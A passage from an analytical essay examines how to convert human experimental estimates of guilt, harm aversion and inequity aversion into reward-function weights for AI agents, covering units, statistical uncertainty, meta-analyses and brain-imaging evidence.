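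The other half of the unit, "per event", makes the number depend on the stakes. Suppose someone's happiness falls by 0.1 points for every cent they cause a partner to lose. If each bad outcome costs the partner 10 cents, a regression that counts events will give a weight of 1. If each costs 50 cents, it will give 5, although the person cares just as much about each cent. In the human experiment, a losing lottery could cost a player from 3 cents to 1.50 euros, and the regression counted each as one bad outcome.

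Mehta and Shah describe their estimate as a prior on the size of the penalty because its standard error is large. This is reasonable for an uncertain number, but a prior for w has to be in the same unit as w. They also note that the human-derived weight is slightly larger than the oracle's weight of 1. This compares happiness points per event with a unitless number, and the human-derived weight would have been far smaller on a 0–10 scale.

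### Converting happiness into an exchange rate

To correct the number, we need to know how much of their own money would have changed participants' happiness by the same amount as the guilt did. The simpler regression that Gädeke and colleagues report for the scanner group gives the effects of both money and guilt on happiness. For example, a lottery might pay s cents more or s cents less than its expected value.

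1. **Happiness per cent of one's own payoff.** Getting the high outcome instead of the low one raised the participant's happiness by 1.02 standard deviations. The high outcome is 2s cents more than the low one, so each cent was worth 1.02/(2s).

2. **Guilt per cent of the partner's shortfall.** When the partner got the low outcome, participants were 0.38 less happy if they had made the choice themselves. The partner was s cents below the expected value, so each cent of shortfall cost 0.38/s.

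3. **The exchange rate.** Dividing the second figure by the first gives 2 × 0.38/1.02 = 0.75.

Guilt over each cent of the partner's shortfall reduced happiness about as much as losing 0.75 cents. The standard deviations and the cents both cancel, so the ratio would still be 0.75 if the ratings had been on a 0–10 scale or the payoffs in euros. The half-spread s also cancels if the lotteries behind the two figures were about equally large on average. This is uncertain because the participants and the algorithm accepted different lotteries.

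The same calculation for the group outside the scanner gives 0.78. A stricter version subtracts the small fall in happiness that came with having chosen even when the partner did well. This version gives 0.57 for the scanner group and 0.84 for the other group. Mehta and Shah could have made a similar conversion, because their regression also has coefficients for the participant's own outcomes.

In their simulation, the repaired weight does worse than the original. Linear interpolation between the published results for w = 0.5 and w = 1 gives a safe rate of about 27% and a KL divergence of about 0.10 at a weight of 0.75, compared with a divergence of 0.0153 at the hand-picked weight of 1. I take this as evidence against the original match, not against the repair, because the repaired weight is in the right unit and still misses the human rate, while the original came close only because the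 experimenters had used a 100-point scale.

The simulation's lotteries were probably more attractive than the real ones, so they are a poor test of any weight. On the lotteries in the human experiment, the threshold rule with w = 0.75 would choose the safe option in 25 of 30 cases, or 83%, which is also far from 48.4%. The gap may arise partly because real people make errors and may like gambling. Another possible reason is that the repaired weight measures the relative strength of two feelings after an outcome, and people may not choose in proportion to how they will later feel.

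### Money for electric shocks

Some experiments measure an exchange rate directly from choices. One example is the loss-aversion coefficient, which is how many times more heavily someone weighs a loss than a gain of the same size. Someone who will risk losing 10 euros on a fair coin toss only if they could win at least 20 has a coefficient of 2, and it would be the same in any other currency.

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured how much money people would give up to spare someone pain. The 160 participants formed 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver. The researchers first gave every participant mildly painful electric shocks, matched to that person's pain threshold. The decider then made 150 to 160 choices alone, each between two combinations of money and shocks, with up to £20 and 20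 shocks at stake. The shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half. The decider always got the money.

A decider might choose between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The second option adds 3 shocks and £5, or about £1.67 per extra shock, so someone who takes it must value avoiding a shock at less than that. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the decider's choices, so the decisions had real consequences. The deciders knew that nobody would find out what they had chosen.

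Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices:

| | Shocks to oneself | Shocks to the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add one shock | 30p | 50p |

People put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own, which psychologists call hyperaltruism. These figures are useful to a designer mainly because they give the rate at which people trade money against pain. If an agent's reward is in pounds and its actions can cause shocks of the same kind, the designer can subtract 0.40 per shock without knowing about happiness scales or how consistently the participants chose.

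The parameter that the researchers fitted to the choices would be less safe to copy. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, write the value of the more harmful option as

V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

and the chance of choosing it as 1/(1 + exp(−β × V)). The parameter κ (kappa) measures harm aversion, with separate values for harm to oneself and harm to others. Because the two weights add up to 1, the model keeps β apart from κ, as the rule in Abels and colleagues' model does. A person is indifferent when V = 0, which happens when the extra money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ). So for someone who would give up exactly 40p per shock, κ is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 if the money is in pounds but 40/41 = 0.98 if it is in pence. The price of a shock is the same in both cases. A designer who finds a published κ has to convert it to a price, using the original unit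 of money, before putting it in a reward function.

### How an exchange rate can still mislead

In the table of prices, people asked for 50p to add a shock to someone else but gave up only 40p to prevent one. An agent that can both cause and prevent harm would need two numbers, or its designer would have to choose one for both.

Curved utility is another problem, because an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose a person's value for money is the square root of the number of pounds they have, and each shock to someone else reduces the total by 0.1. With £4, the person would give up 39p to prevent one shock, because √4 − √3.61 = 0.1. With £16, they would give up 79p. The person's concern for others is the same in both cases, but an experimenter would measure two different exchange rates. An agent that values money linearly and uses either rate would trade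 differently from the person at most other stakes.

In the happiness data, the value of a participant's own payoff also depends on the partner's outcome, so there is no single value of a cent to divide by. In the regression that Gädeke and colleagues prefer, a participant's own high outcome after a partner's choice raised happiness by 0.65 when the partner got the low outcome and by 1.23 when the partner also got the high one. The guilt effect in that regression was 0.45 when the participant also got the low outcome. Dividing by 0.65 gives an exchange rate of 1.38, and dividing by 1.23 gives 0.73.

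A correct exchange rate can also produce the wrong behaviour if the functional form is wrong. In the simpler regression, when participants had made the choice, their happiness was 0.49 lower, sympathy included, if the partner's outcome was low rather than high. We could spread this difference evenly over the partner's gains and losses relative to the expected value, which gives an exchange rate of 0.49/1.02 = 0.48. Or we could count only the shortfall, as Mehta and Shah do, which gives 0.96. Both forms fit the total difference equally well. In the first, the partner's good and bad luck cancel on average, so a risk-neutral agent would gamble as if its guilt weight were zero. In the second, it would gamble only for an average advantage of at least 7.2 points when s = 15.

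People's exchange rates also depend on what they are trading. The deciders in Crockett's experiment gave an average of only 20% of their winnings to charity, although they had paid twice as much to protect strangers as to protect themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) reports the result stated in its title. A weight measured for harming others is therefore a poor guide to the weight on helping them. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, participants divided shocks between themselves and another person without being paid for them, and 15 of 47 kept more than half. The paper contrasts this with a study of trades between pain and money, in which over half were hyperaltruistic. One explanation it offers is that people are especially reluctant to profit from someone else's pain.

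If that explanation is right, the 40p price partly reflects a dislike of money earned by hurting someone. Yu and colleagues make the same point about κ, which would rise if people found others' pain worse or if they valued such money less. A designer who used the price in an agent that trades a partner's pain against time or energy would then give too much weight to the pain, because the agent would not be earning money from it.

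Whether money is framed as a gain or a loss can also affect people's choices. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, deciders traded shocks against gains in some trials and against losses in others. The preference for sparing the other person disappeared when the decider stood to lose money. Both conditions used the same units, so converting units could not have revealed this difference in advance.

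Some comparisons may be more stable than others. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, citalopram, a drug that acts on the serotonin system, made people more averse to harming both themselves and others but did not significantly change the difference between the two. Copying the price of a shock from one condition to the other would therefore have worked poorly, but the difference between self and other was more stable.

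Abels and colleagues tested how well exchange rates carry over between tasks, using language models instead of people. They estimated each model's weights from 15 simple choice tasks, after converting the money in those tasks to a common scale while preserving relative prices. These weights did not consistently predict what the models did in the three games, but weights fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. If people are similar, a designer would do better to take a coefficient from an experiment that resembles the agent's task than from a simpler one that isolates a single motive.

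## How certain and how general a human parameter is

A coefficient with the right unit can still be of little use if it is so uncertain that it is compatible with opposite kinds of behaviour, or if it holds only for the people and the task that produced it. Mehta and Shah treat their uncertain guilt weight as a prior, and how well this addresses the problem depends on what "prior" means.

### Three meanings of "prior"

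A prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new data. For example, a designer might believe that w is probably near 0.7 and almost certainly between 0.4 and 1. New data change a narrow prior less than a wide one.

People also use the word loosely for a default value, such as w = 1 when nothing better is available. A default has no stated uncertainty, so it doesn't indicate how much evidence should be enough to abandon it.

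"Prior" can also mean an assumption about structure, such as the seven emotional systems that Sarma and Hay wanted to start from, or the decision to make a guilt penalty grow with the partner's shortfall.

In practice, Mehta and Shah's weight is a default value. They used only its point estimate, 1.118, to train their agents, so training would have been the same whether the standard error was 0.1 or 100. But they also conclude that human data can act as "quantitative constraints" on a reward function, and a constraint has to rule something out. We can see what their estimate rules out by treating it as a distribution.

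### What the guilt weight rules out

The estimate of w is 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39. If we assume nothing else about w, this corresponds to a normal distribution with 95% of its probability between about −13.4 and 15.6, about 44% below zero, and only 8% between 0.5 and 2.

A negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus, so the agent gains from its partner's losses. With w = −1 and a half-spread of 15, the threshold is −7.5, so the agent accepts lotteries averaging up to 7.5 points less than the safe payoff. At the ends of the 95% interval, the thresholds are about −100 and +117 points.

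Most of this range makes no difference to behaviour, because the agent has already reached one extreme or the other. A lottery is worth m − w × s/2 to the agent. At w = 2 this is m − s, which is the lottery's low outcome, so the agent gambles only if even the low outcome beats the safe payoff. At w = −2 the lottery is worth m + s, its high outcome. If the safe payoff lies between the two outcomes, as it does in any real choice, the distribution divides as follows:

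| Weight w | Probability | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 34% | Always gambles |
| −2 to 0 | 10% | Accepts some lotteries that are worse than the safe payoff on average |
| 0 to 2 | 11% | Gambles if the lottery is sufficiently better on average |
| Above 2 | 45% | Always plays safe |

So there is a 79% probability that the weight makes the agent ignore how good the lottery is. There may be a few exceptions, because Mehta and Shah's simulation draws the safe payoff and the lottery's average separately, so even the worst outcome of some lotteries may exceed the safe payoff. A large group of agents with weights drawn from this distribution would play safe roughly half the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%, but most of them would behave unlike any participant in the experiment.

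A designer could reasonably exclude the negative weights on the grounds that people don't enjoy their partners' losses. That removes the agents that always gamble, but 81% of the remaining probability is on weights above 2, so most of the agents would always choose the safe option. If the designer also excludes weights above 2 as implausible, the data contribute almost nothing to the choice of weight, because the distribution is nearly flat between 0 and 2.

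Mehta and Shah also report a standardised effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.214, which is hard to reconcile with their reported standard error. If d is the average weight divided by the standard deviation across the 40 participants, that standard deviation is about 5.2, and the standard error of the average is only 0.83. The 95% interval would then run from about −0.5 to 2.7, which is far narrower but still includes agents that profit slightly from a partner's loss and agents that never gamble.

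If the published standard error is correct, the study would need about 175 times as much data, or roughly 7,000 participants instead of 40, for a true weight of 1.118 to be twice its standard error.

### Why another analysis of the same experiment was more precise

Gädeke and colleagues found an effect of responsibility in the same experiment without needing thousands of people. Their preferred estimate is 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56), which is 2.85 standard errors from zero, compared with 0.15 standard errors for Mehta and Shah's estimate.

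One reason is that Gädeke and colleagues analysed the happiness ratings themselves, while Mehta and Shah analysed the change from one rating to the next, which contains the random error of both ratings. Mehta and Shah also had to estimate separate effects for many types of outcome since the previous rating, some of which were rare. Gädeke and colleagues looked only at ratings that followed a lottery for two people. They also standardised the ratings, which kept the participants who moved the cursor furthest from dominating the result.

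Mehta and Shah's comparison also leaves out the partner's good outcomes, which may have made their weight impossible to identify. Every lottery for two people gives each of them one outcome, so a participant's good and bad outcomes add up to the same number as the partner's. If the regression includes all four counts, adding 5 to both of the participant's coefficients and subtracting 5 from both of the partner's leaves every prediction unchanged, so many values of the guilt weight would fit equally well.

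Mehta and Shah fitted the regression with a pseudo-inverse, which returns one answer even in this situation. Their description of the counts isn't detailed enough to confirm that the problem arose. Comparing the partner's bad outcomes with the good ones, as Gädeke and colleagues did, would avoid the problem, because subtracting 5 from both of the partner's coefficients doesn't change the difference between them.

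Even the better estimate leaves a designer with a wide range of values to choose from. Dividing the estimate of 0.33 by the effect of the participant's own payoff, as in the earlier unit conversion, gives an exchange rate of about 0.65, with an interval of 0.20 to 1.10. Interpolating between the published results of Mehta and Shah's simulation gives safe rates from about 12% to 45% over this interval. The data show that responsibility matters to people, but setting an agent's behaviour requires much more precision.

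### How far studies agree

A motive has usually been studied in more than one experiment. For common parameters, researchers have combined many estimates in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. Loss aversion is a good example because one small study supplied its standard value for decades.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace the loss-aversion value of 2.25 to a 1992 experiment with 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between lotteries without being paid according to the results. The value was the group's median, and the original publication gave no measure of how much the students differed. Finance researchers still used it in simulations almost 30 years later.

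The published version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. For the Fehr–Schmidt formula, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, did the same with 289 estimates from 40 articles. These are the averages:

| Parameter | Number of estimates | Mean | 95% interval |
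|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 607 | 1.955 | 1.820 to 2.102 |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 145 | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 |
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 144 | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 |

The intervals are narrow because they describe the average across studies, not the range in which a new study or a new person is likely to fall. The median of the 607 loss-aversion estimates was 1.69, which is outside the interval for the mean. Two earlier meta-analyses that Brown and colleagues discuss also found lower averages. One covered consumers' choices between brands and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other applied a single formula to the original data from 17 articles on lotteries and found 1.31. The choice of studies and formula therefore changed the average by more than the interval suggests.

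Estimates of inequity aversion vary even in sign. About 40% of the estimates of α, the aversion to being behind, were zero or negative, as were 15% of those of β, the aversion to being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that being behind matters more than being ahead held in only about 40% of the pairs of estimates.

The averages also depend on whether one corrects for selective publication. Nunnari and Pozzi found some signs that researchers had published significant results more readily than others, though they didn't consider the evidence compelling. Correcting for this possible bias lowers the mean of α to 0.340 and raises that of β to 0.400, making β the larger of the two. The averages also changed as Nunnari and Pozzi added estimates, since a version from five months earlier had 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β.

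An old benchmark can lead to the wrong conclusion about an AI system. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had the language model Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. They estimated the model's α at 0.454 and called this substantially lower than the human value, which they took to be 0.6 to 1.0. But 0.454 is almost exactly the average that Nunnari and Pozzi found for people.

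Corazzini and colleagues also compared another model's loss aversion of 1.54 with the old figure of 2.25 and concluded that the model was less sensitive to losses than people. The newer average of 1.955 supports that conclusion, but the average of 1.31 from the reanalysed lottery experiments would reverse it. A designer's choice of coefficient would likewise depend on which of these sources they used.

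### One number for many people

Even if we knew the average weight exactly, an agent with that weight could behave very differently from the average person, because behaviour often doesn't change in proportion to the weight.

The dictator game shows this, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts an even split when β is above 0.5 and no gift when it is below. In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of people had a β of 0, 30% had 0.25 and 40% had 0.6. The average β is 0.315, so an agent with that β gives nothing. But 40% of this population gives half, so the average gift is 20% of the money.

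A more precise average wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because every value in Nunnari and Pozzi's interval of 0.266 to 0.396 is below 0.5, and the agent would keep everything at any of them. A group of agents with the three different weights would reproduce the average gift, though most of the agents would still give nothing.

People's social motives can differ in direction as well as in strength. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 764 people who had played a foraging game in pairs. Each player predicted the partner's choice, then chose one of nine locations. Locations further forward offered larger rewards but carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each pair ended up at the midpoint of its two choices.

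The researchers estimated a social weight for each person, from −1 to 1. Someone with a weight of 1 goes wherever they expect the partner to go, and someone with a weight of 0 follows only their own preference. Someone with a negative weight moves the other way to cancel out the partner's influence on the midpoint. The mean was 0.34 and the standard deviation was 0.41.

An agent given the average weight of 0.34 would always compromise to some extent. But 22.3% of the people had weights of zero or less, including 17.7% who pulled against their partners. The average doesn't show this minority, and a team of identical agents with that weight would never have to deal with a member who behaves this way.

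The standard deviation probably exaggerates the real differences between people, because each person's social weight comes from only 60 joint decisions and some of the spread is estimation error. The formula was the best of three models for 68% of participants. The rest were fitted better by a model in which the partner changed the participant's attitude to risk, or by one in which the participant ignored the partner. The 0.34 is a weight on the partner's expected choice, so it can't be used as a weight on the partner's payoff.

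In some experiments, the average describes few of the participants. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose repeatedly between two symbols. Participants had to learn from experience that one symbol usually earned them more money but gave another person a painful shock, while the other usually earned them less money and gave a painless shock. Of the 79 people in the online version, 29 came to favour the symbol with the painless shock, 24 favoured the one that earned more money, and 26 had no clear preference.

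An agent with a weight halfway between those of the considerate and lucrative groups would choose each symbol about half the time. It would resemble the third of participants who had no clear preference, rather than either of the groups the designer had averaged. When the same experiment was run in a brain scanner, 13 of the 27 participants were considerate and only 3 were lucrative, so the average also depends a lot on who takes part. The scanner participants were all women and were older on average than the online group.

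### Other tasks and other places

Whether a parameter holds across tasks is a separate question from how much it varies between people. Fornari and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that one can. They estimated a weight for each person, from 0 for someone who cares only about the shocks to 1 for someone who cares only about the money. The 27 participants in the scanner also did a second task, in which they watched someone receive a painful stimulus and could give up money to make the next one milder. Each euro reduced the pain by one point on a ten-point scale.

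People who put more weight on money in the learning task donated less in the second task (a rank correlation of −0.47). None of the questionnaires on empathy and attitudes to money predicted the donations. The weight therefore seems to reflect something stable about a person.

However, a correlation is not enough to import the weight into an agent's reward function. It shows only that people kept roughly the same order in both tasks, which would still be true if everyone had donated twice as much. To set how many euros an agent should give up, a designer would also need to know how the weight converts into euros.

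The learning task also shows how a weight can work perfectly well until the task changes. Fornari and colleagues tested three models that explained the first ten choices in each round about equally well:

- In the combined model, a person immediately adds up money and shocks, using the weight, and learns only the total value of each symbol. This is how an ordinary reinforcement learning agent works when its reward function gives it one number.
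- In the late-weighting model, a person learns about money and shocks separately and applies the weight only when choosing.
- In the early-weighting model, a person also keeps them separate but applies the weight while learning, and so learns little about the outcome they care less about.

The researchers then announced that one of the outcomes would stop, and they looked at each participant's next choice. After hearing that there would be no more shocks, the considerate participants chose each symbol about half the time. The early-weighting model predicts this for people who had learned little about the money. The combined model predicts that they would stick with the considerate symbol, because they would have learned only that it has the higher total. The late-weighting model predicts a strong switch to the lucrative symbol.

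An agent with the correct human weight and a single reward number would therefore have matched these people for ten choices and then failed on the eleventh, because it would have used the weight in the wrong place.

The type of task also affects the Fehr–Schmidt weights. Across many studies, Nunnari and Pozzi found higher α and lower β in games where players respond to each other than in decisions that one person makes alone. α may be higher in these games because some people reject low offers to punish whoever made them. In a formula without a term for punishment, this would raise the estimate of α, which is meant to measure dislike of being behind. If so, α from a bargaining game would be too high for an agent that makes decisions alone.

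In the same meta-analysis, participants from France, Italy, Spain and Turkey were more averse to being ahead than those from the United States and northern Europe. These differences are between separate experiments, so they may partly reflect how the experiments were run, but they still make it hard to call any one value of β the human value.

Okada and colleagues found that a social weight can depend on which players are paired, even when they all run on the same language model. They gave copies of Llama-3.3-70B different attitudes to risk and paired them up. The average weight was 0.39 when a cautious agent played with a neutral one and 0.00 when a neutral agent played with a bold one. If human weights depend on the partner to a similar degree, an average from one set of pairs could be misleading when applied to another.

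### How guilt changes with the number of wrongdoers

The guilt weight comes from an experiment in which one person made each decision. An AI agent may well share its decisions with others, and the weight doesn't determine how large each agent's penalty should be in that case.

In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with groups of four people who each estimated a number of dots. If anyone made a mistake, another person received an electric shock. The participant then decided how many tokens to give that person as compensation. The other group members were actors and the person receiving the shocks didn't exist, so the researchers could vary the strength of the shock and how many people had made a mistake.

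After the game, participants rated how guilty they would feel in different situations. Guilt rose with the strength of the shock and with the participant's share of the responsibility. The researchers modelled the compensation separately, and the best of their eight models was

compensation = κ × harm / number of wrongdoers + η

Here κ is how strongly a person responds to their share of the harm, and η is what they would pay whatever their share. This κ is different from the one for harm aversion. With κ = 2 and η = 1, someone who alone caused a shock of strength 4 pays 9 tokens. If all four group members made a mistake, each pays 3.

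The formula is for payments made after the harm has happened, so it may not apply to guilt that people try to avoid when making a decision. Still, it shows that a designer would have to decide whether each agent in a group takes the full guilt penalty or a share of it. Suppose four agents, each with a guilt weight of 0.75, jointly approve a gamble that leaves a partner 12 points short. Each agent loses 9 points of reward if it takes the full penalty, or 2.25 if the four divide it equally. If the gamble also gains each agent 6 points, each agent's net reward is −3 with the full penalty and 3.75 with the divided one.

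Both rules give the same answer for a single decision-maker, so the estimate from Gädeke and colleagues couldn't help a designer choose between them, however precise it became.

### What a careful import would involve

A careful designer would first combine the available studies. The estimated guilt effect is 0.37 standard deviations in one group of participants and 0.33 in the other. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined estimate of 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.50. Using the scanner group's figure for the effect of a person's own payoff, the designer can convert this to an exchange rate of about 0.69, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.98.

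This is useful as a statistical prior. Suppose the designer then observes people making choices in the agent's own task and estimates w = 0.60, with a standard error of 0.20. Combining this estimate with the pooled prior gives 0.66, so the earlier experiments get more weight than the new data. With Mehta and Shah's distribution as the prior, the estimate would stay at 0.60.

The designer also has to account for the uncertainty when building the agent. Training one agent to maximise its expected reward over all the possible weights does not do this, because the reward is linear in w and its expected value therefore depends only on the average weight. An agent trained this way with Mehta and Shah's distribution would behave exactly like one with w = 1.118, and the standard error of 7.39 would have no effect on its behaviour.

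Training separate agents with weights from across the interval would avoid this. In Mehta and Shah's simulation, interpolation gives safe rates of about 14% for w = 0.39, 24% for w = 0.69 and 39% for w = 0.98. If the designer would accept any of these rates, the exact weight doesn't matter much. If not, the published experiments are not precise enough to set the weight.

Differences between people don't shrink as researchers collect more data, so they need separate treatment. To simulate a population, the designer can give each agent its own weight, drawn from the distribution across people. A single agent can have only one weight, so the designer has to decide which behaviour the agent should reproduce, such as the average gift or the most common choice, and then find a weight that produces it.

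The range of weights tested should also be wider than the pooled interval, which covers only the random error in one research team's task. Alternative ways of converting the same happiness ratings into an exchange rate gave values from 0.48 to 1.38, so the choice of method alone can move the weight outside the interval.

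## What brain measurements add to behavioural ones

Importing a guilt weight makes sense only if the experiment measured guilt. Happiness ratings can't show whether it did, because a drop in happiness looks the same whatever caused it. Gädeke and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains, which could in principle help identify the feeling. The scans suggest that the brain responds differently to a partner's bad luck when the participant is responsible for it, but it is much harder to show that this response is guilt, or to turn it into a value for w.

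### The response in the insula

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in one part of the brain become more active, the blood there carries more oxygen a few seconds later. Researchers divide the image into tens of thousands of small blocks called voxels and estimate how much the signal in each voxel changes after one kind of event compared with another.

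Gädeke and colleagues analysed scans from 40 participants, after excluding four who had moved their heads too much. The insula, a region folded inside each side of the brain, responded more to a partner's low outcome if the participant had chosen the lottery. The difference remained after the researchers subtracted the response to high outcomes, a step that should remove any general effect of having made the choice.

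They also tested each voxel separately and found a cluster of 22 voxels at the front of the left insula that responded more to a partner's low outcome after the participant's own choice, with an effect size (d) of 0.59 standard deviations.

The estimated effect size is probably too high. Gädeke and colleagues kept only voxels that passed a cut-off of p < 0.001, and with 40 participants a voxel needs an effect size of about 0.52 to pass. Any cluster found this way would appear at least that strong, even if the true effect was smaller.

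Testing so many voxels also produces false positives. With 50,000 voxels, about 50 would pass that cut-off by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests. Gädeke and colleagues corrected only for the voxels in the left anterior (front) insula, because earlier studies had often linked the anterior insula to guilt. The corrected p-value was 0.024. It would have been roughly twice as high if they had also included the right anterior insula.

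A journal reviewer objected that this was circular, because earlier analyses of the same scans had already identified the insula. The reviewer also argued that researchers should ideally register their choice of region before a study. Gädeke and colleagues replied that they had taken the region's boundaries from an independent anatomical map, which answers the concern that they might have drawn them around their own result. But without a registered plan, nobody can check whether they would have chosen the same region if the earlier analyses had identified a different one.

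The unequal losses complicate the scans as well as the happiness ratings, because both compare responses to the same events. Earlier studies had linked the anterior insula, among other regions, to risk, so part of the difference could come from the lotteries themselves.

### From the insula to guilt

Concluding from an insula response that someone felt guilty is a reverse inference, meaning an inference from brain activity to a mental state. It is less reliable the more often the same activity occurs without that mental state.

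Suppose a researcher considers guilt and some other unpleasant feeling equally likely. If the insula responds in 80% of experiments that cause guilt and 10% of those that cause the other feeling, a response raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 89%. If it instead responds in 60% of the experiments that cause the other feeling, the probability rises only to 57%.

These percentages are invented, but the real situation is probably closer to the second case. Gädeke and colleagues cite studies that link the anterior insula to disgust, empathy with people in pain, charitable giving and awareness of emotions in general. Damage to the region is associated with less altruistic attitudes, which suggests that it matters for social behaviour but doesn't show that it is specific to guilt.

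Gädeke and colleagues did not ask participants which emotion they felt. They argue that asking about guilt might have changed what people felt or encouraged socially desirable answers, and that any list of emotions would have been incomplete. These are reasonable arguments for leaving the question out of the main task, but the researchers could have asked it afterwards. They suggest asking participants directly in future work.

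Gädeke and colleagues' best evidence from the scans is a comparison with a published brain signature of guilt. Another team derived this signature from two experiments in which participants' mistakes caused a partner pain. The signature gives each brain voxel a weight, so it can be more specific than activity in one region. They multiplied each participant's responses by these weights and added up the results. A positive total means the response resembles the signature.

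The totals ranged from −40.1 to 36.7, with a median of 6.97, and were positive more often than chance would predict (p = 0.017). The published statistics imply that 28 of the 40 participants had a positive total and 12 a negative one. This supports the guilt interpretation for the group as a whole. The evidence would be more convincing if Gädeke and colleagues had also tested signatures of other emotions, since the responses might resemble one of those just as closely.

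The resemblance to the signature was not significantly correlated with the size of each person's guilt effect in the happiness ratings (rank correlation −0.058, p = 0.725). This isn't strong evidence against guilt, because each person's measurements were probably very noisy. The main happiness analysis used only about 21 ratings per person, or roughly five for each combination of who had chosen and how the partner had done.

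Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If repeating each measure gave results that correlated at only 0.2 with the first set, even a perfect underlying link would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between the two measures, which is too small to detect reliably with 40 people. A designer couldn't use these scans to work out which participants felt more guilt, whether the link is missing or hidden by noise.

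The guilt weight could reflect shame at least as much as guilt, because it comes from comparing outcomes by who was responsible. In an experiment on mistakes that led to electric shocks, Zhu and colleagues found that responsibility affected shame more than guilt, while the amount of harm affected guilt more than shame.

Which emotion a person feels matters to a designer because different emotions call for different terms in the reward function. For example, a person who feels like a failure after a bad choice might feel the same when gambling alone, so an agent built to copy that feeling would need a penalty for its losing gambles even when it has no partner.

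### What a brain response would need to set a coefficient

Mehta and Shah estimated their guilt weight from behaviour alone. As a next step, they propose replacing that estimate with each participant's own brain response. They could do this with the existing dataset, but they would first need a way to convert the response into a value for w.

Suppose a partner's loss produces an insula response of 0.2 in one person and 0.6 in another, in whatever unit the analysis uses. Neither number is a value for w, for the same reason that a number of happiness points isn't. To convert the responses into values for w, the designer would have to compare people's brain responses with their choices.

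If the first person chooses as if w = 0.5 and the second as if w = 1.1, and w changes linearly with the brain response, someone with a response of 0.4 should have w = 0.8. The choices set the scale of w. The scan only helps to predict w for people whose choices nobody has recorded, and asking those people to make some choices would usually be cheaper than scanning them.

The conversion would also require each person's brain response to be stable. If the second person's response were 0.6 on Monday and 0.3 on Friday, the predicted weight would fall from 1.1 to 0.65 even if the person's behaviour hadn't changed. Gädeke and colleagues scanned each participant in two runs. In their analysis across regions, a model that allowed responses to differ between the runs fitted better than one that didn't. A designer would need to know how consistent each person's response is, preferably across different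 days.

Finally, the brain response has to be related to what people choose. The insula response in this experiment came after the lottery, when participants had already decided. It might still affect later choices if people learn to avoid the feeling, but Gädeke and colleagues leave open whether changes in happiness affect subsequent choices. Participants in the scanner also gambled about as often for themselves and a partner as for themselves alone, so their behaviour showed little sign of guilt for the brain response to explain.

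The only finding from the moment of choice was that activity in the left insula was most closely linked to activity in part of the right frontal cortex when participants gambled for themselves or played safe for both players. This suggests that the insula has some role in social decisions, but a correlation between two regions does not give the rate at which people trade their own money against a partner's.

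The scans may be more useful for choosing a functional form. Gädeke and colleagues found a cluster in the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, whose response followed the partner's prediction errors more closely after the participant's own choices than after the partner's (corrected p = 0.022). These prediction errors were what the partner received minus the lottery's expected value.

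Prediction errors can be positive or negative, so this region seems to track a partner's good luck as well as bad luck. A reward function modelled on it would increase the reward when the partner did well. The insula result concerns low outcomes and fits a reward that only penalises shortfalls, like Mehta and Shah's. Of the two, only the shortfall penalty would make a risk-neutral agent gamble less. The scans provide some support for both forms, so the designer would still have to choose.

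### Changing the weight by stimulating the brain

Researchers can get better evidence that a brain process affects people's choices by changing that process. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, did this by passing weak alternating currents through electrodes on the scalp. The same laboratory had earlier found that people chose more altruistically when activity in a frontal and a parietal region (towards the back of the head) was more synchronised. The link appeared mainly when participants had less money than their partners.

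The new study analysed 44 participants, who each made 540 decisions with real money at stake, each time choosing between two ways of dividing tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. In some, both options left the participant with less than the partner, and in others both left the participant with more. Hu and colleagues based their main analysis on about 312 decisions per person in which the more generous option cost the participant something.

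During the task, the electrodes stimulated both regions in step at 72 cycles per second, in the gamma band. For comparison, participants also received stimulation at 12 cycles per second, in the alpha band, and a sham treatment with the current on for only 2 seconds in every 27. Participants didn't know which they were getting.

Hu and colleagues then fitted a model of choice in which each person puts some weight on the partner's payoff and the rest on their own:

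| | Gamma | Alpha | Sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic choices, overall | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Altruistic choices, when behind | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Altruistic choices, when ahead | 20% | 19% | 20% |
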